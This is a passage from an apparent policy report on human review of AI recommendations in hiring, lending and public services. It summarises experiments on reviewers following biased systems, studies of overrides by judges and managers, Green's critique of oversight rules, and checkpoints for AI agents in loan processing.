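| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
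| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants followed it so closely that their rates did not differ significantly from the system's. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still favoured the system's preferred race between 85% and 91% of the time. After statistical correction, all the differences between severe bias and no bias were significant, but some of those between moderate bias and no bias were not.

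The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, overstates the result. The participants were members of the public, and the largest group, 39%, said they had a little experience of hiring and managing people. The 90% figure applies only to severe bias. However, participants who reported more hiring experience did not behave detectably differently, so the headline may not be far wrong about recruiters.

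A more important limit is that following the system never meant choosing a worse candidate. It never recommended the unqualified man, so a reviewer could use it to break a tie and lose nothing in that round. The experiment therefore shows how easily bias passes through a reviewer who has no other reason to prefer one candidate, but not whether she would accept a recommendation that the CV plainly contradicts. Still, near-ties are common when 600 people apply for ten jobs, and a small push in the same direction across many of them adds up to discrimination.

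Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit-association test. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here racial groups and high or low status. Employers already use similar tests in unconscious-bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13% less likely to choose Asian candidates for low-status ones.

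This is weak evidence for the remedy. Taking the test first had a statistically significant overall effect on how much choices depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers did not report that the test changed how closely people followed the system, so it may simply have made them think about stereotypes, whether or not they were using AI. Participants' test scores also did not predict their choices.

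Doubting the quality of the system's recommendations gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system was severely biased against them. In a smaller experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), cited by Wilson and colleagues, 260 people assessed German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the system's advice when they noticed that it was biased. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice racial bias, because it usually becomes visible only across many files.

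### Professionals who knew the system could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These participants were closer to the real work than the American participants and had more information. They had a financial stake in choosing well and were warned if their system used gender and nationality.

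The experiment used real applicants but simulated jobs and loans. A few months earlier, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up numbers. They had also played a game in which each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, turned it into 300, and decided how much to give back. The HR professionals "hired" people for the adding task, and the bankers "lent" to the borrowers. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on an interview questionnaire. Each professional's payment depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had done, or how much money that person had returned.

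About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

Most participants gave the grades little weight. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system, and those with a system earned no more than those without one. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is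 reasonable, but the summary's phrase "just as likely" to follow either system could give the impression that people followed both closely.

Even this weak influence changed the results. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led participants to discriminate against both women and Italian applicants. If an employer chose one applicant from each of a thousand such pairs and followed the system's preference 55% of the time, it would pick about 550 of the favoured applicants and 450 of the others, even if its staff thought of themselves as sceptical.

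Before making their choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences affected decisions about equally in all three groups, so the system's advice seems to have influenced decisions alongside the preferences, without strengthening or weakening them.

This makes it harder to interpret Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that people followed the generic system more often when they shared its preferences. A banker who prefers German applicants will agree more often with a system that favours Germans even if he gives its advice the same weight in every case, so this agreement does not show that he trusts the system more when it confirms his views.

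In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put its interests first. They also said they rarely found out whether a decision had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Thirteen volunteers are not a representative sample of two professions, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may recognise a discriminatory recommendation and still let it stand.

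The experiment's obvious weakness is that adding up numbers is a poor proxy for doing a job, and returning experimental money is a poor proxy for repaying a loan. Participants also had to choose between two people, whereas a lending officer usually compares one applicant with a threshold and can ask for more documents.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed real recruiting work for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal, and Kaya works there. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts between 15 and 25 people. Before the search begins, a system recommends 100 candidates, and the recruiter can check or skip them. The search results do not show names, photographs or gender.

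The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, using all the CVs available at the time. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal, and a ratio of 0.8 means women's rate was four-fifths of men's.

| How candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| System's top recommendations, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
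| Recruiters who checked the recommendations, all their contacts | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from the manual search that followed | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 does not strongly support this, because the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry or how hard the vacancy looked. They may have used them for vacancies where more women would have been contacted anyway.

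A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the list, the system's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from that list had a ratio of 0.79. Their judgement removed a little over a quarter of the gap. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. But recruiters could not see gender, so it seems at least as likely that they were judging CVs differently from the system, which learned from earlier decisions, some of them made when recruiters could see names and photographs.

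The ratios cannot show whether any particular recommendation was wrong, because the researchers did not establish which candidates were qualified for which vacancy, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. The mix of vacancies is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since men were over-represented among the people contacted in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Departing from the recommendations is probably easier at Jobindex than at the retailer, because a Jobindex recruiter has to select each person she wants to contact, and her screen shows no instruction to reject the others.

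Influence from AI can also improve decisions. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments in which finalists selected with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from CVs.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score is older and comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a system gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. It labelled reports "mandatory" investigations when they had the highest predicted risk of a child being taken into care, and staff could decline to investigate these only with a supervisor's approval.

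The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the information behind the scores, so screeners had sometimes seen a score that was too high or too low. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and analysed decisions on 11,802 reports.

The screeners took the system into account but did not follow it blindly. Among reports whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated 58% before they had the system and 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

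The screeners were better at spotting risk that the system had understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports with understated scores that reached them, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners' extra concern therefore seems to have been justified.

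When the system overstated the risk, the screeners corrected it noticeably only among the very highest scores. Even among reports wrongly labelled mandatory, more than half went to an investigation. This matters for credit because banks refuse reliable borrowers when their risk is overstated, and staff who are good at spotting understated risk may not be equally good at spotting overstated risk.

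De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had information from the call and could look up the family's records, where the correct history was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the system existed. The system showed a score without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to check the records. The study could not test these reasons because it examined past decisions, and it is unclear whether staff hired after the system arrived would do as well. The loan officer, who had three minutes and a summary that left out the cancelled bill, was in a much worse position.

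The screeners may never have realised that the scores were wrong. Of the reports that should have been mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. That could happen if they judged these reports mainly on the call and the records rather than the score. The families would benefit just the same, but because the screeners had formed their own view of the case, not because they were skilled at detecting faulty scores.

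### Selective adherence

Earlier research also found that people may defer to advice about some groups and not others. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in experiments about evaluating teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

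In the first experiment, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, did not reproduce the effect of ethnic background. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which the researchers thought had made officials more alert to discrimination.

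Selective adherence probably does occur, but later studies show that reviewers can also pass on a system's prejudice without sharing it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, people's own preferences mattered just as much without AI as with it, which does not suggest that they were using the system as cover for prejudice. Participants in the Washington study followed severely biased recommendations whether the bias matched American stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them.

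### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

A deployer that misunderstands why its reviewers defer may choose the wrong remedy. Hiding the score until a reviewer has formed an opinion might help if the score is influencing her judgement, but it will do little if she expects to be blamed for disagreeing. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

*Anchoring* means starting from a number and adjusting too little. An officer who sees a score of 570 may decide that an applicant is "probably too risky" and then read the file with that in mind. None of these studies isolates anchoring, which would require testing whether reviewers' decisions were affected by a number they knew to be meaningless. The fault in Allegheny County came closest to a test, because it changed the number but not the facts of the case. The wrong number made little difference for the most serious reports.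 In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the system's grades affected choices even after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics, but either anchoring or trust in the system could have caused that.

Reviewers may also defer because they think the system knows better. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's comparison of an algorithm with a human expert suggests that people do not give machines special authority. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But what people say about trust may not predict what they do. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, cite research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted its inconsistent recommendations.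 The Washington study had no human adviser for comparison, so its participants might have followed a colleague's suggestions just as closely.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment isolates prejudice because it changed the teacher's background while keeping the advice the same. An exploratory result from the Washington study points the other way. Participants who said that the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average in response to severe bias that matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when the bias contradicted the stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious to these participants. If so, reviewers who know about common forms of discrimination could still miss an unfamiliar one, such as marking down applicants from a particular postcode.

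The last explanation is that a reviewer feels less responsible when a system has already made a recommendation. No study here isolates this effect, since none varied who would have to answer for a bad decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. The Italian and German professionals who put their employer's interests first may have felt less responsible for unfair results, but they may equally have felt very responsible to their employer, and interviews cannot easily separate the two.

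### From experiments to daily work

Experiments are good at showing that a recommendation caused a change in someone's decision. Wilson and colleagues could make the candidates equally qualified and vary only the system's advice, which no employer can do with real applicants. The experiments support the conclusion that biased advice can affect people's choices, including those of professionals who have been warned about it.

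The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to a workplace. In the Washington study, two of the three rounds with AI contained biased recommendations, and participants finished within half an hour. At the bank whose system is wrong in two cases out of a hundred, an officer who reviewed 12 files, the number of pairs each professional saw in the European experiment, would have a 78% chance of seeing no wrong recommendations. Participants in a short experiment with many errors have little time to develop learned carelessness.

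An experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which recruiters used AI of different quality, hints at what happens when errors are rare. According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters with higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If the same happens in daily work, participants in experiments where the system is often wrong may be more alert than real reviewers.

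In other ways, experiments probably make reviewers look worse than they are. A participant choosing between invented CVs cannot phone an applicant, check another database or ask a colleague who knows the employer on the CV. The Allegheny screeners could use the call and the county's records, and they had previously done the job without a score. Their decisions also affected real children, which may have made them more careful, or more reluctant to dismiss a warning.

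Some of these differences make a bank's own officers more likely to accept a wrong recommendation and others make them less likely, and nobody has measured them well enough to say which effect is larger. A bank therefore can't use the Washington study's 90% or the Joint Research Centre's 55% to estimate how often its officers would accept one. Both figures come from people who had never done that bank's work and were using systems it does not own.

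## Choosing which cases a person reviews, and when

A deployer that wants people to catch a system's mistakes has to decide which recommendations they review. Reviewers can get every case, only refusals, only cases with scores near the threshold, a random sample, or only cases that applicants contest. The deployer can also let the system decide alone and provide the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. Reviewers can read only a limited number of files properly, so the choice largely determines which mistakes they have a chance to correct.

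### Cases read for each error within reach

Suppose a lender handles 2,000 applications a day. Its system recommends refusing 600 and approving 1,400, and 100 of these recommendations are wrong, meaning a careful underwriter with all the facts would have decided the other way. The errors are 55 refusals and 45 approvals. About 300 applications score close to the threshold, and these include 60 of the errors. One in fifty refused applicants contests the refusal, and half of those who do are right.

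All these figures are assumptions. A real lender would have to estimate its own, and the ranking of the options could change.

| What a person reads | Cases read per day | Wrong recommendations within reach | Cases read per reachable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Refusals only | 600 | 55 | 11 |
| Middle band of scores | 300 | 60 | 5 |
| Random 2% sample | 40 | About 2 | 20 |
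| Contested refusals only | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Nothing (full automation) | 0 | 0 | – |

An error is "within reach" if it lands in front of someone who could correct it. Whether she does is a separate matter.

**Reviewing every case** is the only option that gives reviewers a chance to catch all 100 errors, and it fits the UK regulator's view that human involvement must cover every candidate. But 19 out of 20 files need no correction, so reviewers get into the habit of confirming the AI's output, and the lender needs enough staff to read 2,000 files properly. A second layer of review may not help. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. After June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so "detain" became a much more common recommendation. Officers became only slightly more likely to override the tool, and their supervisors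 offset this by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

**Refusals only.** The lender reviews only the people it is about to turn away, who have the most obvious grievance. It misses all 45 wrong approvals, some of which will leave borrowers with debts they cannot repay. It also relies on reviewers to notice when a system has overstated a risk. The Allegheny County call screeners were worse at this than at noticing when it had understated one. In hiring, this option saves little work, because the retailer with ten jobs and 600 applicants would have to review 590 of them.

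A person can review **a middle band of scores**, because errors tend to cluster near the threshold, where a small mistake is enough to change the result. In the example, the band contains more errors than the refusals do, in half as many files. But this method misses errors that push a score outside the band, and a single wrong record or a bias against a whole group can move a score that far. The woman with the cancelled phone bill scored 570 against a threshold of 600, so a band from 570 to 630 would just have included her. If the false default had lowered her score by another ten points, nobody would have reviewed her file.

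Reviewers may also be easiest to sway in the middle band. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on advice has an excuse if the release goes badly.

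A 2% random sample does almost nothing to catch errors, since 98 of the 100 errors go through unread, but it lets the lender estimate the system's overall error rate. The other forms of partial review cover only selected cases, and the error rate among contested refusals or borderline scores is a poor guide to the rate among other cases. After 20 working days, the random sample would contain 800 cases and about 40 errors, enough to estimate the system's error rate at 5%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. If the reviewers miss errors, the estimate will be too low.

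**Reviewing only contested cases** has the best ratio in the table, because the applicant looks for the error herself. She knows, for instance, that the phone company cancelled the bill. But in the example, 49 of the 55 wrongly refused applicants never complain, and nobody contests an approval.

Legally, a lender that reviews only contested cases has already automated its decisions. In the UK it must therefore provide safeguards, which, according to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, include a right to ask for a person to intervene. In the EU it would also need one of the exceptions to Article 22. Full automation with safeguards is cheap and consistent, and it makes clear who decides. It suits decisions that depend on a few facts the lender can verify, and it fails when the system is poor or when people don't know they have grounds to object.

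Timing limits what each option can achieve. A reviewer who reads the file before the decision letter goes out can prevent a wrong refusal. A week later, the applicant may have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the original decision will still have been automated. Holding a refusal for a day does the applicant little harm. It is harder to put off reviewing an approval, because the lender cannot easily recover money it has paid out.

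Most lenders would do better to combine the options than to pick one. The lender in the example could have people review applications in the middle band before any decision. They could also review any refusal based on a single adverse record, which would have caught the phone bill. The lender could add reviews of a small random sample of all other cases and a proper route for complaints. Refusals that nobody reviews would still count as automated decisions.

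### Whether a person improves the result

Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. Suppose the lender's reviewers catch half of the wrong recommendations they see, and that every mistake does equal harm. If they read all 2,000 cases, they correct 50 errors, but they do more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than 2.6% of the 1,900 correct recommendations. The limit is about 5% if they read only refusals and 12.5% if they read only the middle band, although that band also contains the most borderline cases, where reviewers are most likely to make mistakes.

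Three bodies of evidence suggest that reviewers often exceed such limits.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to consider the rating but didn't require them to follow it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. Longer stays mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

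The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that their applicant pool allowed. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

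One objection is that some managers had unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows about 12% longer. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4% and the estimate was imprecise. Managers also did not appear to be trading tenure for speed, since exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

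The study had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants had turned the job down. The result still held in pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. A more important limit for oversight is that the study compared managers with one another. It found that managers who often overruled the test did worse than those who rarely did, but this does not show that managers should never overrule it. The study also measured how long people stayed, and a test can predict that well and still be unfair to some applicants.

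In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) directly compared bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States with an algorithm. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. A judge who detains more people will have fewer defendants who miss court or commit new offences, even if her judgement is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

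That comparison has the same problem that lenders have with refused applicants, because nobody knows how the people in detention would have behaved if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released people much like those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the behaviour of the people the lenient judges released.

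On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in experience and politics, and they overrode about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

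The successful judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

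A lender has to choose its reviewers as carefully as its cases, and it can't do that from their CVs, because the good and bad judges had similar backgrounds. It also can't count on outside pressure to make reviewers better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

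The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The researchers put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

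| Comparison | Average effect of combining (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two alone | –0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | –0.27 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | –0.54 |

So working with AI usually improved people's results, but adding a person usually did not help when the AI was already better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

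The results varied widely between experiments, and few resembled a lender's review of loan applications. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2023, so it probably outperforms people on more tasks now than it did then. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant. Having a person review the middle band also divides the work in advance, though by case instead of by task, so there is little direct evidence for the option that looks best in the lender's arithmetic.

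The reviewer of the phone bill can still help, because an officer who finds out that a debt never existed is correcting a fact. The bail judges and hiring managers were mostly setting their own forecasts against a statistical one, and people tend to forecast less accurately. Better information also appears to have helped the Allegheny screeners, who could look up the right records, and the best bail judges, who used facts the algorithm lacked. A lender should therefore send people the cases where they can find out something the system doesn't know, and be wary of asking them to second-guess a score using the same data.

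### Green's argument that oversight rules protect the wrong people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made solely by an automated system, some require that staff be free to override it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what any of these policies expect of them. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

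If so, the policies themselves do harm. A public body can buy a system that nobody would trust to decide alone, promise that staff will check it, and so get approval for something it should have rejected. In response to calls for more overrides, Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs frequent correction, or stop using it if nobody can improve it.

Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is pointless.

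Oversight rules also shift blame down to the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation". In the loan case, the bank would be doing the same if it disciplined the officer for confirming the refusal but did not question whoever set her target of 140 files a day.

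Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than removing the reviewers and leaving the algorithms running. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to make a written case that the use crosses no red line (police facial recognition is his example of one that does) and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. It would also have to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs. Green accepts mainly or wholly automated decisions where that need is low and the algorithm is trustworthy, but thinks people should decide without the algorithm where the need is high and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

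If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it would have to show that the combination works, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. Once the system was in use, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, for instance for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to review the agency's report and approve the system before the agency could use it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

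Some recent work supports him. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people now use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes companies sound clean. They argue that the phrase hides what the person does and achieves.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. Gaube and colleagues use the term for a wider arrangement, in which an operator may watch single outputs, an expert may review borderline cases, developers may study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer may check that the operators and developers talk to each other. They agree that oversight cannot deal with every risk, and they count the mistakes people introduce among the risks it has to reduce. On that view, the reviewer's failures are a reason to build the rest of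 the arrangement, which could include much of Green's proposal.

Some of Green's criticism is also out of date. He complained that no policy defined "meaningful" oversight, but the California and Colorado rules now do. Under Colorado's rules, the deployer should also have evidence. Green acknowledged the Allegheny study as an exception to the pattern he described, which is important for anyone deciding what information to give a reviewer.

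Green's alternative, approval in advance, can stop a bad system, but individual errors still need someone who can find and correct them. A council that approves a credit model in March cannot know that a phone company will report a false default in June. Private lenders and employers also have no elected body to approve their systems, although their boards could demand the same written case before buying one. Green's questions are worth asking in his order: whether to use the system at all, then whether there is evidence that people can oversee it, and only then which cases they should read.

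### When an agent acts before anyone looks

The system described so far produces one recommendation per case, which gives the lender an obvious point for human review. An *AI agent* plans a task, breaks it into steps and carries them out, often using other software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people now expect the human in such a workflow to prevent unintended harm and to authorise consequential actions, roles that come from aviation and from debates about autonomous weapons.

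Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with an agent that takes 12 steps per application. It fetches the credit file, matches the records to the applicant, asks her for payslips, reads her bank statements, calculates her income, and eventually drafts a decision. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 11% of applications will contain at least one mistake. At 2,000 applications a day, the agent takes 24,000 steps. A person who spent ten seconds approving each step would need about 67 hours to get through one day's work.

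The mistakes are not independent. If the agent attaches a stranger's debt to the applicant at the second step, the remaining ten steps may be done correctly but with the wrong facts, and the final summary will look sound. The agent may also turn someone down without recommending refusal, for example by closing an application as incomplete because it can't read the applicant's photograph of a payslip. If the lender sends its reviewers only the recommended refusals, they would never see that case.

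*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for a person. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall results. A person can't approve every action of a long-running agent. Monitoring works only if some signal distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. Reviewing results afterwards requires a record of what the agent did, whereas a record of predictions is enough for a scoring system. The book recommends combining the roles according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

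The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the ICO and the regulators for financial conduct, competition and communications, has reached a similar position. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must get human approval before it continues. It warns that agents can take several steps almost at once, such as comparing offers, accepting terms and paying, and that errors can spread from one agent to the next, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. The paper is explicitly not a statement of policy and does not say where the thresholds should be.

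The clearest place for the lender to put a checkpoint is immediately before any action that affects the applicant and is hard to undo, such as refusing her, closing her application or reporting her to a fraud database. The agent should have to stop there until a person responds. If it can proceed after an hour without a response, the lender is only notifying someone of the action, not requiring them to review it.

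Another checkpoint belongs much earlier, at any fact that many later steps depend on. In lending, this could be the match between the applicant and her credit records. Checking a doubtful match at the second step involves a single question, while a reviewer who finds the mistake at the end has to work back through everything the agent built on it. The lender can limit these checks to matches where the name, address or date of birth disagrees, but this has the same weakness as reviewing only the middle band, because a confident wrong match will pass.

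The lender can also require the agent to get approval for certain actions, such as using a new source of data. It has to log everything else the agent does so that reviewers can draw a random sample of full application records, which should include closed and abandoned applications.

Using an agent does not reduce the lender's legal duties. Richard Nevinson of the ICO says that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the regulator accepts that agents become harder to oversee as they gain autonomy. It also doubts that leaving governance to end users will always work, so suppliers may have to build in controls before deployment.

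The ICO is preparing more detailed rules in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. To inform the code, it opened a call for evidence on 8 October covering six themes, including accountability and automated decision-making (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists that guidance as forthcoming, so for now deployers have to set their own thresholds for human review and be ready to justify them.

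## Giving reviewers the information to disagree

Everything on the lending officer's screen came from the system that recommended refusing the £8,000 loan, so she could not have seen that the recommendation was wrong, however carefully she read.

If a system is wrong in two cases out of a hundred, a reviewer who sees only its recommendation does best by confirming it every time. Assuming that wrongly confirming and wrongly overriding do equal harm, she should override only if she has evidence that is more than 49 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. A letter cancelling the debt would easily meet that standard, but a feeling that the applicant seems reliable would not. In the middle band of scores, where one recommendation in five was wrong in the earlier example, the evidence would only have to be more than four times as likely.

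### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewers need the source documents first. For a loan, these are the payslips, the bank statements and the credit agency's actual entry, with the creditor's name and the date. For a job, they are the CV and the applicant's answers in her own words.

A study of debt cases suggests that it also matters how easily reviewers can reach the right page. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Staff there spend about four minutes checking whether a company that has bought a debt may win its case without a hearing, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers built a language-model assistant that marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not, quotes the passage it relied on and links to the page.

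They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment, where accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, even though they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, presumably because checking a quotation takes seconds.

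The students had up to ten minutes per case. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so copying its answers would also have improved their results. Links to the file also can't help a reviewer find a fact that the file lacks, such as the cancelled bill.

A reviewer needs facts that the model did not use. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the examples of a recent job change and temporary financial hardship. In a 2019 post summarised by the law blog Data Protection Report, the ICO similarly said that reviewers without other information tend to rely on the system's output. In the ICO's hiring example, the system counts years of experience and the reviewer also considers a face-to-face interview.

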